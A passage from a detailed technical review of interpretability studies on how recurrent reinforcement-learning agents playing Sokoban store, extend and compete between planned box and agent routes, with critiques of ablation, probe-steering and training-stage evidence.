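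The state that a channel carries into a step combines what the network computed from the previous observation with information retained from earlier steps. The ablation separates the two by rerunning the network on the previous observation, starting from a state of zeros, and copying the result into the chosen channels. The copied values contain only what the network can compute from that observation in three ticks. The network then processes the current observation as usual.

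Suppose a box-right channel has built up an eight-square route over several steps, and a fresh run of three ticks produces only two squares next to the box and two next to the target. After the replacement, the channel holds only those four squares. The network can extend them during the current step, but the next replacement shortens the route again.

| Channels with erased memory | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved |
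|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 | about 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 | about 45% |
| All non-path channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 | about 69% |

The last column applies each drop to the 76.6% of medium levels that the intact network solves. (The drops must be relative, since the paper also reports a drop of 100% for a network that solves nothing.)

Erasing the 59 path channels could do more damage than erasing the 37 non-path channels because there are more of them. Erasing a random subset of 37 path channels removes this difference, and it still reduces the network's performance about four times as much as erasing the non-path channels. The subset leaves 22 path channels intact, and on average seven or eight of those would be box-movement channels. Because several channels store the same direction, parts of many routes probably survived.

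The drop from ablating the path channels probably reflects more than the loss of remembered routes. A memoryless network trained for comparison solves 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC with ablated path channels solves only 32%. Training fitted the DRC's weights to routes that persist from step to step, so interrupting those routes may also disrupt later computations. But erasing the non-path channels also creates a mismatch between old and new activations, and it lowers the solve rate much less.

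### Why the next-action channels survive

The 37 non-path channels include all eight next-action channels (GNA and PNA). Ablating them leaves their main function intact because the network computes the next move afresh at every step, so these channels don't need their values from the previous step. The path channels still supply the route, and the next-action channels still extract a move from it. The small drop of 10.5% therefore doesn't show that the network can work without the next-action channels.

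The same applies to the entity channels, because the targets are visible in every observation. In informal notes, the team calls one of them, L1H10, "very important" because ablating it affected the network on 18 of 20 levels. The team also found that ablating L1H9, a combined path channel, only made solutions slightly longer on some levels. The notes don't include the ablation method for either channel, but the contrast shows that a channel can matter a great deal without storing a route.

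Taufeeque and colleagues think the non-path channels hold some lasting information for heuristics that influence the choice of move. This could account for the 10.5%, but so could path channels that the team left unlabelled, such as L2H19. Erasing the unlabelled channels separately from the next-action and entity channels would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Changing a single move

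Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations according to the channels' labels and checked whether the agent made a different move, because erasing a channel can't confirm its label. If a channel labelled box-down actually stored upward pushes, the agent would still play worse without it.

For example, if the agent is about to go right from d1, an edit can lower the GNA channel for "right" at d1 and raise the one for "down". The test used 10,000 single-step transitions from Boxoban levels. The edit counted as successful if it could make the agent take any of the alternative actions.

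| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| PNA channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| GNA channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The scores for the PNA and GNA channels confirm that these channels control the next move, even if the memory ablation might suggest otherwise. These scores are also the least surprising, because the channels come just before the network's final stage. Two or three other groups of channels separate the box-movement channels from the output, so their score of 86.3% is better evidence that the network uses the stored route.

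The test covers only the next move. A box-movement channel also marks squares from which a box will move 10 or 20 steps later, and a successful edit doesn't show that those marks will control the agent when it reaches them.

Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels scored low because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The test included pushes. If the edits always worked on walking moves and never on pushes, a score of 53.2% would mean that about 47% of the moves were pushes. Scoring the walking moves separately would test their explanation.

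However, this explanation doesn't fit easily with the weights. During a push, the route passes from the box-movement channels through the agent-movement channels to the GNA channels, so editing the agent-movement channels should still have an effect. Perhaps the box-movement channels, which the edit leaves unchanged, restore the original route at the next tick.

### Counting any alternative as a success

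The success criterion comes from the 2024 paper, in which Taufeeque and colleagues edited h and c with their probes on medium validation levels. They noticed that the network resists some edits. If an edit calls for pushing a box against a wall from which it could never reach a target, the agent doesn't push it there. They therefore tried all three directions other than the one the box would really take, and counted a success if any of them worked. They also reported the average over all three:

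| Probe | Average over three directions | At least one direction works |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 43.7% ± 0.6 | 77.8% ± 0.9 |
| Agent directions | 7.1% ± 0.3 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Next box | 5.5% ± 1.0 | 15.1% ± 2.5 |
| Next target | 4.6% ± 0.8 | 13.2% ± 2.0 |

For the box probe, an average of 43.7% means that about 1.3 of the three directions (3 × 0.437) work per position on average. For the agent probe, the figure is about 0.2, almost the same as the share of positions in which at least one direction works, so more than one direction hardly ever works in the same position. The channel scores also count a position as a success if at least one direction works, so 86.3% doesn't mean that an experimenter can make the agent push a box in any chosen direction 86.3% of the time.

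The size of the edit also matters. Adding a fixed multiple of the probe's weight vector p made the second network choose moves at random. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen threshold α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

Here ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are two channels, with p = (2, −1) and h = (0.1, 0.4), so the score is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. To reach α = 1, the score must rise by 1.2. Since ‖p‖² = 5, the edit adds (1.2/5)p = 0.24 × (2, −1), which gives h′ = (0.58, 0.16) and a score of 1.16 − 0.16 = 1. If the score is already above α, the edit changes nothing.

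A low threshold may leave the agent's move unchanged, while a high one can cause random moves. The team tried several thresholds and reported the best result for each probe, so a poor threshold is unlikely to explain the agent probe's low score.

### When the agent probe works

The agent probe does better when the boxes leave the agent a choice. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which one box stands next to its target and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. Without an edit, the agent takes three steps along the right-hand path, then turns round and goes left. When the researchers use the agent probe to make an edit on the first step only, the agent commits to whichever path they marked.

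In a similar level with two equally good routes for the box, the agent probe no longer has an effect, but the box probe makes the agent commit to one route. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on box directions, and uses agent directions when the box directions don't determine the next move. This would explain why agent edits often fail in ordinary levels.

The network can also discard an edited route. In an almost empty level, the team used the box probe to lay out a route with several turns and repeated the edit for four steps. The agent followed the route during those steps but switched to one with fewer turns once the edits stopped. The stored route therefore controls the agent's moves, but the network keeps revising it, so a single edit may not last long enough to change a whole episode.

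### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested control over whole episodes in the first network. Their edit adds the probe's weight vector for a class to the cell state at one square:

g′ = g + w(k)

For example, if k is "down", the 1×1 probe's score for "down" at that square rises. The main experiment added the vector without scaling it.

The experiments used two kinds of level, each with a short and a long way to solve it. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either path. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth box along either route. Without edits, the agent takes the short way. Each kind has 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs.

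The edit has two parts. The first adds the vector for "never" to every square of the short route, at every step of the episode. The second adds one direction at the start of the long route, which is the first square the agent would enter in Agent-Shortcut levels and the square where the box starts in Box-Shortcut levels. The second part stops once the agent has entered that square or pushed the box off it.

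An edit succeeds only if the agent solves the whole level by the longer route. As a control, Bush and colleagues used vectors from untrained probes with random weights, scaled to about the same length. The table gives the average success rate over five probes, with one standard deviation:

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random |
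|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 1 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 2 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors are more successful on average than random vectors in all six comparisons. The evidence is strongest for box routes in layer 2, where random vectors almost never work, and weakest for box routes in layer 0, where the gap is about 25 points.

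The random vectors' success rates vary so much that their averages can mislead. For agent routes in layer 2, the average is 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in roughly 70% of the levels. A random vector on every square of the short path can evidently be enough to keep the agent off it, which leaves only one other path. Five random probes give only a rough idea of how often this happens.

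Bush and colleagues edited only one square of the long route, but the plans they decoded after four steps follow that route. The added vector can't directly produce the arrows beyond the edited square, so the network must have extended the route itself.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well edits with it steer the agent. For box pushes, the 1×1 probes are about equally accurate in layers 0 and 2, but edits with them succeed much more often in layer 2. The most accurate box probe is in layer 1, but its success rate falls between those of the other two layers. Layer 2 may give the best results because the network's final stage reads it directly.

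### Varying the edit

Bush and colleagues also scaled the vectors and edited up to three squares of the long route. Very small vectors had little effect, and very large ones reduced the success rate, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing extra squares helped when the vectors were small but did harm when they were large.

Leaving out the "never" vectors on the short route lowered the success rate much more for agent routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two kinds of route differently, and that avoiding squares marked "never" matters more for the agent's path.

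A simpler explanation is the position of the remaining edit. In Box-Shortcut levels, the added direction is on the box's own square, where it competes directly with the first push of the short route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, it is on the first square of the long path, so the short path can stay marked. Without the "never" vectors, the agent has two marked paths and may still take the short one.

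### Solving levels that the agent fails

Steering an agent onto a worse route could work partly by disrupting the better one, so Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent solve levels that it normally fails. They built 200 Cutoff levels, laid out much like the corridor levels described earlier. Without thinking steps, the agent seals the corridor with the first box and solves none of them, but with enough thinking steps it solves the vast majority.

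They tried three edits, again with vectors from the probes:

- The agent edit marks the target at the entrance as a square that the agent will cross on its way into the corridor.
- The box edit marks a push that moves the first box out of the way.
- The combined edit does both.

They repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved the first box. With suitable strengths and layers, the edits allowed the agent to solve levels without any thinking steps. (The paper shows the success rates only in charts.)

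The agent edit is the most informative of the three, because it doesn't specify what to do with the box. It adds the information that the agent will walk into the corridor, which the network would otherwise obtain by extending the route back from the far end. The agent then pushes the box in a different direction. In the corridor recordings, the same change occurred after the route reached the entrance during thinking steps. The edit suggests that the route's arrival caused that change.

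Thinking steps alone are enough to solve most of these levels, so any disturbance that delays the first push might succeed just by giving the network more time. This makes the random-vector control especially important. In layer 1, the box edit did no better than random vectors, while the agent edit was highly successful. In layer 2, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit.

Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between the agent's path and the box's route in layer 1, or between layers 1 and 2. An edit to the agent's path in layer 2 would then come too late to change the box's route. But layer 2 feeds back into layer 0 at the next tick, so this explanation also requires the edit's signal to weaken along the way.

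### Whether the probes are causal

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". They say the probes give weight both to path channels and to channels that merely correlate with them, which makes editing with probes less effective than editing the channels directly.

The mechanism is plausible. Suppose channel A controls the move, and channel B usually has the same value but doesn't affect the move. A probe with a weight of 1 on each channel predicts the move well. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 1 adds 0.5 to each channel, so only half of the change reaches A. A stronger edit would compensate, but it would also push B further from its normal range, which may disturb other computations.

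For box movements, however, the scores give the claim little support. The box probe reaches 82.5% ± 2.5 and the box-movement channels 86.3% ± 2.1, so the intervals overlap between 84.2% and 85.0%. The difference is 3.8 points, with an uncertainty of about 3.3 if these are independent 95% intervals. The 2024 paper's figure of 77.8% for a box probe would make the gap larger, and the later paper doesn't explain why its own figure is higher. Even at 77.8%, the probe can usually be used to change the agent's move. The 2024 paper called the box probe causal, and the later paper's review of related work also describes some of the earlier probes as causal.

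The claim fits the agent probe much better. The probe predicts the agent's route fairly well but scores 20.7%, compared with 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. Including pushes could lower both scores, so it doesn't readily explain the gap. The comparison may not be perfectly matched, though, because the agent probe's score and interval are identical to those in the 2024 paper. The team probably reused them instead of retesting the probe on the new transitions.

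The agent probes that Bush and colleagues trained, by contrast, steer the first network through whole episodes in at least 90% of levels. This rules out the general claim that probes on DRC networks find only predictive representations. It doesn't show that the low score in the second network is wrong, because the two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
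|---|---|---|
| Network | First | Second |
| State edited | Cell state c | Hidden state h and cell state c |
| Agent label | How the agent enters a square | How the agent leaves a square |
| Size of edit | Probe vector, unscaled | Smallest change that reaches a threshold |
| Levels | Built with two workable routes | Ordinary medium levels |
| Success | Solves the level by the longer route | Makes one of three alternative moves |

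The success criterion is stricter for the first network, since one changed move isn't enough. But its levels make steering easier, because the edit always points to a route that solves the level. In an ordinary position, the agent's next move may have no good alternative, and the second network resists at least some harmful edits. Bush and colleagues also suppressed the short route at every step, which kept the first network from returning to it.

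The agent probe's success in the level with two equally good paths suggests that the choice of levels explains much of the difference. A direct test would run the second network on Agent-Shortcut levels and edit it first with the agent probe, then through the agent-movement channels. If the probe still did much worse there, the likely cause would be the extra channels it gives weight to.

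## Other training runs, stages of training and networks

The channel catalogue, kernels and channel edits all come from one training run, and a network of the same design trained in another run could store its routes differently. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random seed.

### Labelling channels automatically

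The four extra networks have 384 hidden-state channels in total, so the team labeled them with a simple automatic method instead of by eye. For each channel, the method uses the AUC, which earlier separated short-term from long-term channels, to measure how well the activations predict future box and agent moves in each direction. It tries different shifts and both signs, and gives a channel a label if its AUC for that label is above 0.95. To find pooled-next-action (PNA) channels, it first averages each channel over the whole board.

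On the second network, the method found three of the four grid-next-action (GNA) channels and all four PNA channels. For the box-movement and agent-movement channels, its F1 score against the hand labels was 73.7%. The table compares the hand-made catalogue with the automatic counts:

| Network | Box | Agent | Total | Short-term | Long-term | GNA | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network, by hand | 20 | 10 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
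| Second network, automatic | 31 | 7 | 38 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra network A | 21 | 7 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra network B | 28 | 8 | 36 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra network C | 27 | 8 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Extra network D | 27 | 6 | 33 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

(The total covers only box and agent channels. The paper identifies the extra networks by run codes instead of letters.)

The automatic counts are similar across the five networks, but the first two rows, which describe the same network, differ considerably. At least 11 of the 31 channels that the method labeled as box channels must be ones that people had put in another group. Many are probably combined path channels, because the method has no label for a channel that stores several directions. L1H4, for example, has opposite signs for pushes to the left and right, so it could pass the test for either direction.

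If the comparison used the 30 channels in the first row, an F1 of 73.7% means that about 25 channels are on both lists, about 13 only on the automatic list, and about 5 only on the hand-made one. Doubtful labels in the catalogue, such as those for L1H2 and L1H23, may explain some of the disagreements. Still, a person inspecting the extra networks would probably count fewer box-movement channels than the 21 to 28 in the table.

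The search also gives each channel many chances to pass. If it covers the same 25 shifts as the earlier regression, it tests 25 × 2 signs × 4 directions × 2 kinds of movement = 400 combinations per channel. The AUC threshold of 0.95 is demanding, though, since a channel that only separated walls from floor reached 0.8 in the earlier example. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how many channels pass without storing a route, but the team reports no such control.

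There is less evidence for long-term channels. Network A has only two, so at least two of the four directions have none by this count. That network may store later pushes in channels that the method misses, or it may have another way of handling boxes that cross the same square.

### Kernels in the extra networks

Taufeeque and colleagues then averaged the kernels between the channels they had found. In all the networks, they saw both forward and backward kernels that extend a plan in a straight line. These kernels have large weights along the route's direction and near-zero weights elsewhere.

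Their claims about the winner-takes-all mechanism are less consistent. In the main text, they report it for all four extra networks, but in the appendix they write that "most networks" show it. They also describe the weights between different directions as "negative or weaker", and a weaker positive weight would not suppress anything. Suppose two channels have activations of 0.50 and 0.46, and each adds half of the other's value to its own. They become 0.73 and 0.71, so both grow and the gap between them halves, whereas it widened in the earlier example of suppression.

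The replication covers the channels, the straight kernels and the winner-takes-all weights. The team reports no turn kernels, backtracking tests, memory ablations or edits for the extra networks. Five runs therefore support the account of how routes are stored and extended, but the causal tests of single channels come from only one run.

### When the winner-takes-all weights appear

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined saved copies, or checkpoints, of the second network from different stages of its training. At each checkpoint, they averaged the weights between short-term box-movement channels for the same direction ("self") and for different directions ("cross"). They combined the two averages into an index:

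index = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

For the first 10 million steps, both averages are close to zero and the index is about −1. The index then rises quickly and reaches +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the full winner-takes-all structure has emerged by then.

The index can't show this, because it ignores how strong the weights are. At the end of training, self is about 0.5 and cross about −0.2:

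(0.5 + 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.2) = 1

If both weights were a hundred times weaker, the result would be the same:

(0.005 + 0.002) / (0.005 + 0.002) = 1

The index is 1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, and −1 when the signs are reversed, regardless of the weights' size. The jump therefore reflects a change of sign, which can happen while both weights are tiny. With a cross weight of −0.002, a channel at 0.5 would reduce the competing channel by only 0.001 per update, far too little to decide between two routes.

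The two averages are more informative. They continue to grow after 19 million steps, so the mechanism probably becomes effective gradually. The analysis also appears to use the fully trained network's channel labels at every checkpoint. A channel that stores downward pushes at the end of training may store something else after 5 million steps, in which case its early weights are weak evidence about competition between routes.

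The team writes that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all weights emerge in distinct phases, but describes measurements of only the winner-takes-all weights, so it is still unclear which emerges first.

### The benefit of thinking steps during training

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the second network's solve rates with eight thinking steps and with none, and found that the thinking steps began to help within the first 70 million training steps. The sign change at 19 million training steps falls within that period, which is compatible with the winner-takes-all weights contributing to the benefit.

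The benefit later grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, also reported that the benefit slowly fades, but only on easier levels.

This need not mean that the network makes less use of the extra time, because as it improves, it fails fewer medium levels that thinking steps could help it solve. At the end of training, six thinking steps raise the solve rate by 6.9 points on hard levels, from 42.8% to 49.7%, and by 4.7 points on medium levels. But as a share of the levels that the network would otherwise fail, the gain is larger on medium levels, at about 20% compared with about 12% on hard levels.

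### Probe scores and thinking steps in the first network

Bush and colleagues looked for a link between the stored routes and the benefit of thinking steps. They saved a checkpoint of the first network every million transitions during the first 50 million of its 250 million training transitions. They trained new probes at each checkpoint, because the labels depend on how the agent plays at that stage. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent could solve with five thinking steps but not without them.

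The probe scores rose early in training, but after 50 million transitions they were still somewhat below those of the finished network. Checkpoints with higher probe scores also tended to solve more additional levels when given thinking steps. Bush and colleagues call this correlation strong, but they show it in a chart and give no coefficient. The correlation holds for the cell state of all three layers.

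The result could have contradicted their account if the agent had benefited from thinking steps long before the probes could decode its routes, because the benefit would then have had to come from something else. But the correlation can't show that the routes produce the benefit, because all 50 checkpoints come from one training run, during which many abilities improve together. For example, the share of levels solved without thinking steps would probably also correlate with the probe score.

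The measures add two complications. An agent that has barely learned to play may wander, which makes its future moves hard to decode however it stores them. The count of extra levels, as the paper's appendix defines it, includes levels gained through thinking steps but doesn't subtract levels lost, so it would be positive even if those steps only changed which levels the agent solved.

In a second comparison, Bush and colleagues measured how much the probe score rose between the first and fifteenth tick of the thinking steps at each checkpoint. Checkpoints with a larger rise again gained more levels. This ties the benefit to routes that change during the wait, rather than just to routes that are easy to decode, but the data come from one training run. Comparing many runs at the same stage of training would help separate the effect of the routes from that of general progress.

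### Other DRC sizes

To test whether the results depend on having three layers and three ticks, Bush and colleagues trained two more networks for 100 million transitions each. The DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per step, and the DRC(9,1) has nine layers that run once. Both perform nine layer computations before each move, like the DRC(3,3).

The DRC(1,9) solves 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solves 94.2%. The original network solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered test set, but it trained two and a half times as long. With five thinking steps, the DRC(9,1) solves an additional 5.3% of medium levels, while the DRC(1,9) solves only 0.8% more. If the test again used 1,000 levels, 0.8% is eight levels, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

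The 1×1 probes clearly outperform the baseline in both networks, though in the DRC(9,1) they do so only at some of the later layers. In that network, box pushes are easy to decode from the sixth, seventh and eighth layers, and the agent's route from the eighth and ninth. Where the 1×1 probes do well, 3×3 probes add little.

This may explain why the DRC(9,1) takes more steps than the other two networks to form its routes. If a route grows by one square each time a layer that stores it runs, the three such layers in the DRC(9,1) extend it by only three squares per step, compared with up to nine in the DRC(3,3).

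The decoded routes in both networks become more accurate during thinking steps. In the DRC(1,9), they improve over 45 ticks even though the agent solves hardly any extra levels, so a higher probe score does not necessarily mean a better plan.

Edits with the probe vectors also steer both networks onto longer routes. In the DRC(1,9), edits to the agent's path work very well. Edits to box routes work less well, but still much better than random vectors. In the DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues had to multiply the vectors by four. Box edits in this network worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, even though the probes are slightly more accurate in the eighth. Perhaps the network determines the box routes in the sixth layer and the later layers mostly pass them on.

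In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues examined an even smaller network, a DRC(1,1) with one layer and one tick. They report that their main findings about the second network also hold for this one. It solves only 28.1% of medium levels, or 33.9% with six thinking steps, so a network can benefit from extra time without having several ticks per step.

### A network without memory

Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network made of blocks that each add their result to their input, for 250 million transitions. It has 24 blocks with 32 channels each. It carries nothing from one step to the next, so it has to recompute any route it uses before every move.

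The 1×1 probes' scores rise until about the tenth block for box pushes and about the sixteenth for the agent's route, then fall. Bush and colleagues infer that the ResNet first computes how to move the boxes and then the agent's route. The same order appears in the weights of the second DRC network, which copies box routes into the agent-movement channels.

When box routes were decoded from each block of the ResNet at the first step of four levels, the routes formed a successful plan by the tenth block in two levels but not in the other two. In one of the successful levels, the routes in early blocks led both left-hand boxes to the same target, and later blocks redirected one of them. A DRC reuses the same weights at every tick, but each ResNet block has its own. If the ResNet's routes also grow step by step, training must have produced the necessary weights separately in many blocks.

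Edits with vectors again multiplied by four were very successful in the first block, although the probes are more accurate in later blocks. In the later blocks, edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to the box routes, which fits the order Bush and colleagues propose.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different ResNet, and in the introduction to their 2024 paper they report a causal plan representation in it. (Their list of findings instead credits it with pacing, probably through a numbering error, since a network without memory gains no thinking time by walking in circles.)

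### Mini PacMan

Sokoban suits these networks unusually well because its rules are local and most of each level stays fixed. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million transitions on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Four power pills let it eat the ghosts for 20 turns.

The Agent Approach Direction label from Sokoban produced little evidence of stored routes, possibly because of the game's rules. Every floor square starts with food, and the agent has to eat all of it to finish a level, so it will eventually visit nearly every square. A label that covers the rest of the episode is therefore a poor indicator of where the agent is going now.

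After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues limited the labels to the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe could then predict which squares the agent would visit, and a 3×3 probe did only slightly better. The 3×3 probe did much better when the probes also had to predict the direction. The network may store directions across neighbouring squares, or it may mark only the squares to visit, and the 3×3 probe can infer the direction from the marks around each square.

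The decoded squares tend to form connected paths, often towards a pill or an edible ghost. Unlike in Sokoban, large parts of these paths change during play. Bush and colleagues suspect that their labels only correlate with what the agent stores, and they call the results very preliminary. They chose the 16-step labels after their first choice failed. They also report no edits for this agent, so it isn't clear that the decoded paths influence its moves.

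### Path channels beyond the DRC(3,3)

The experiments on other architectures and on Mini PacMan decode future moves but don't identify the channels that hold them. The DRC(1,9) would be a good place to look for path channels because it has only 32 channels to inspect. Examining it would also test whether the second network has duplicate channels mainly because they let routes grow faster. If so, the DRC(1,9) should have fewer duplicates per direction, because a network with a single layer can't gain speed this way.

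A search of preprints posted since June 2025 for path channels in other agents returned only the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. The search was narrow and may have missed work that describes similar channels under a different name. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that transformers, ResNets, recurrent networks without a grid-shaped state, and networks trained on other games may learn a different algorithm.

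## Plan, value function or search

Both groups use terms from planning algorithms to describe the stored routes. Bush's group calls them plans. The FAR.AI team has also compared the routes' activations to a value function and called the network a mesa-optimizer. How well these terms fit depends partly on how strictly the researchers define them.

### Three conditions for planning

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually say that an agent plans if it uses an explicit model of its environment before acting. MuZero, for example, learns a model of a game and searches with it. DRC networks have no separate model, so Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans, in their sense, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them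 influence its actions.

The first network forms something very like a plan, since connected routes grow tick by tick before the agent moves. But its map of directions only partly determines the order of pushes. The arrows show the order for each box, because each push takes the box to the next arrow, but not the order between boxes. If two boxes need two pushes each and their routes don't cross, there are six ways to interleave the four pushes, and all six produce the same map. The probes for an ordered list of moves found little, so the network probably doesn't store the order between boxes elsewhere in a simple form.

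The evidence that the routes influence the agent's moves is strong. When Bush's group edited box routes in the last of the network's three layers, the agent solved 80.6% of levels by the longer route, compared with 4.1% when the edits used random vectors.

Evaluation is harder to establish. Bush and colleagues count it as evidence of evaluation when a network avoids or improves bad plans, which is a weaker standard than their own definition. A network can drop a bad route without predicting where it leads. For example, it can apply a rule against pushing boxes to a wall with no target beside it by using only the current board.

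The best evidence comes from the Cutoff levels, where sealing a corridor makes the level unsolvable. One edit marked only the agent's future walk into the corridor, and this made the agent push the box, which would have blocked that walk, in a different direction. This is close to evaluating a push by its consequences, though it shows a conflict between two routes rather than a prediction of the whole board after the push.

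In Sokoban, predicting consequences matters most for avoiding deadlocks, which are positions that make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI have not traced how the second network avoids them. They mention "deadlock prevention heuristics" as one use of negative activations in the short-term channels, but they don't describe how these heuristics work.

### Heuristics that take several steps

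In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between having a plan and searching for one. They defined a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They called the evidence for a plan conclusive because the box probe could be used both to predict the agent's behaviour and to change it, but wrote that the same experiments gave "very little evidence in favor of *search*". In one level, the box probe first showed a route down and right for a box and later a different route, but they never saw two plans at once.

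The thinking time the network needed on a level did not correlate with the number of positions expanded by A*, a standard search algorithm that expands one position at a time, starting with those that have the shortest estimated solution. This is only weak evidence against search, because the network extends many routes in parallel, so its thinking time needn't match the number of positions A* expands.

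Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out the alternative that the network uses a heuristic that takes several steps to compute, perhaps because each convolution passes information only a short distance. They gave two arguments against this. The pool-and-inject shortcut carries information across the whole board at once, so distance should matter less. And a ResNet, which covers a much larger area in a single pass, plays worse than the DRC. They considered this weak evidence.

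The researchers' later analysis of the weights undermines the argument from pool-and-inject, because that shortcut doesn't transmit positions and so can't carry a route. The network extends routes through 3×3 kernels, and the routes fade on large boards unless the researchers strengthen those kernels. Distance therefore strongly affects what the network computes.

The weights, however, supply the two things that were missing in 2024. In the level with two equally good routes, both are visible at the same tick, and the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels let one route suppress the other. Each kernel is a simple local rule, as is each operation in an ordinary search program. The process resembles search because its intermediate results are alternative routes and the network keeps one of them.

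This answers the 2024 objection for a single box's route. It doesn't show how the network decides which box goes to which target, or in what order to move the boxes. Heuristics may well make those decisions. Taufeeque and colleagues call the unlabelled channels "heuristics" because these channels sometimes matter on harder levels, but haven't identified what they compute.

### Path activations as values

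The second network has a value function in the ordinary sense, because its final stage estimates future reward. In *Interpreting learned search*, the June 2025 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues consider the activations in the path channels analogous to a value function, because these activations carry information about how good a route is and determine which route survives.

The comparison has some merit, because negative values spread along a blocked route and the stronger of two competing directions wins. Other parts of the network can then make a route more or less likely just by adding or subtracting activation along it.

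A true value depends only on what can happen from a position onwards. Suppose walls trap a box at the start of a corridor that leads to a target. A box on the corridor's last square would be one push from the target, so that position would have a high value however the box got there. But the network's forward kernel can carry negative activation from the blocked start to that last square. Taufeeque and colleagues recognise this difference and describe the value of a route as an equilibrium between activations that spread in both directions. The activation at a square would indicate whether the whole route is workable, rather than how much reward remains from that point.

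The activations also seem to leave out the cost of each step. Take a level with one remaining box, and suppose that every move is a push. The last push earns 11 points, every push costs 0.1, and training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. With n pushes to go, the value is:

V(n) = 11 × 0.97^(n−1) − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97^(n−1))

This gives about 8.5 for a route of 7 pushes and 6.5 for a route of 13. A value function that matched the training reward would give the shorter route a clearly higher value, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the value in the path channels doesn't capture route length at all.

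The estimate from the final stage depends on the length of the route. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. But the convolutional layers never receive it, so it can't affect which route they select.

### Two routes of length 13 and 7

To test whether the network prefers short routes, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by a left route of length 13 or a right route of length 7. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting hidden state and let the network complete them.

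| Squares missing from the longer route | Squares missing from the shorter route | Route that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Longer |
| 3 | 2 | Shorter |

When each route is missing two squares, both reach the target, but the longer one arrives with a higher activation and suppresses the other. When the longer route is missing a third square, the shorter one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours the route closer to completion, whatever its total length.

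In ordinary play, the shorter route is usually also the first to connect, because routes start as short segments and grow by about one square per convolution. If both routes grew from their two ends at one square per update, the route of length 7 would connect after about four updates and the route of length 13 after about seven. By then, the short route would already be suppressing the long one. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths similarly. It explores outward at a constant rate, so the first path to reach the goal is the shortest, and it doesn't have to compare lengths. Writing both routes into the hidden state removed the short route's usual head start.

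The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of route length. The longer route won the even race because straight extension gave it a higher activation on arrival, so the outcome depended on the shape of the routes near the target. There may have been a small penalty for length that was too weak to offset this advantage. Varying the length while keeping the last few squares the same would test for such a penalty. Activations also fade with distance on large boards, which puts long routes at a disadvantage, somewhat as a discount would.

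If the network favours whichever route is furthest along, a completed route should also be hard to replace. That could explain why the first network kept the old route in two of the five levels where Bush's group removed a wall, both times after the second or third step.

### Four components of a search algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that a search algorithm needs. It must represent states, which in Sokoban are the positions of the agent and all the boxes. It also needs a transition model to determine which states each action can lead to, a heuristic function to choose which states to explore next, and a value function to choose which plan to follow when the search ends. They argue that parts of the second network correspond to all four, but no match is complete.

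| Component | What the second network has | Missing or not traced |
|---|---|---|
| States | The present board, and routes for the boxes and the agent | Future boards with every box in place |
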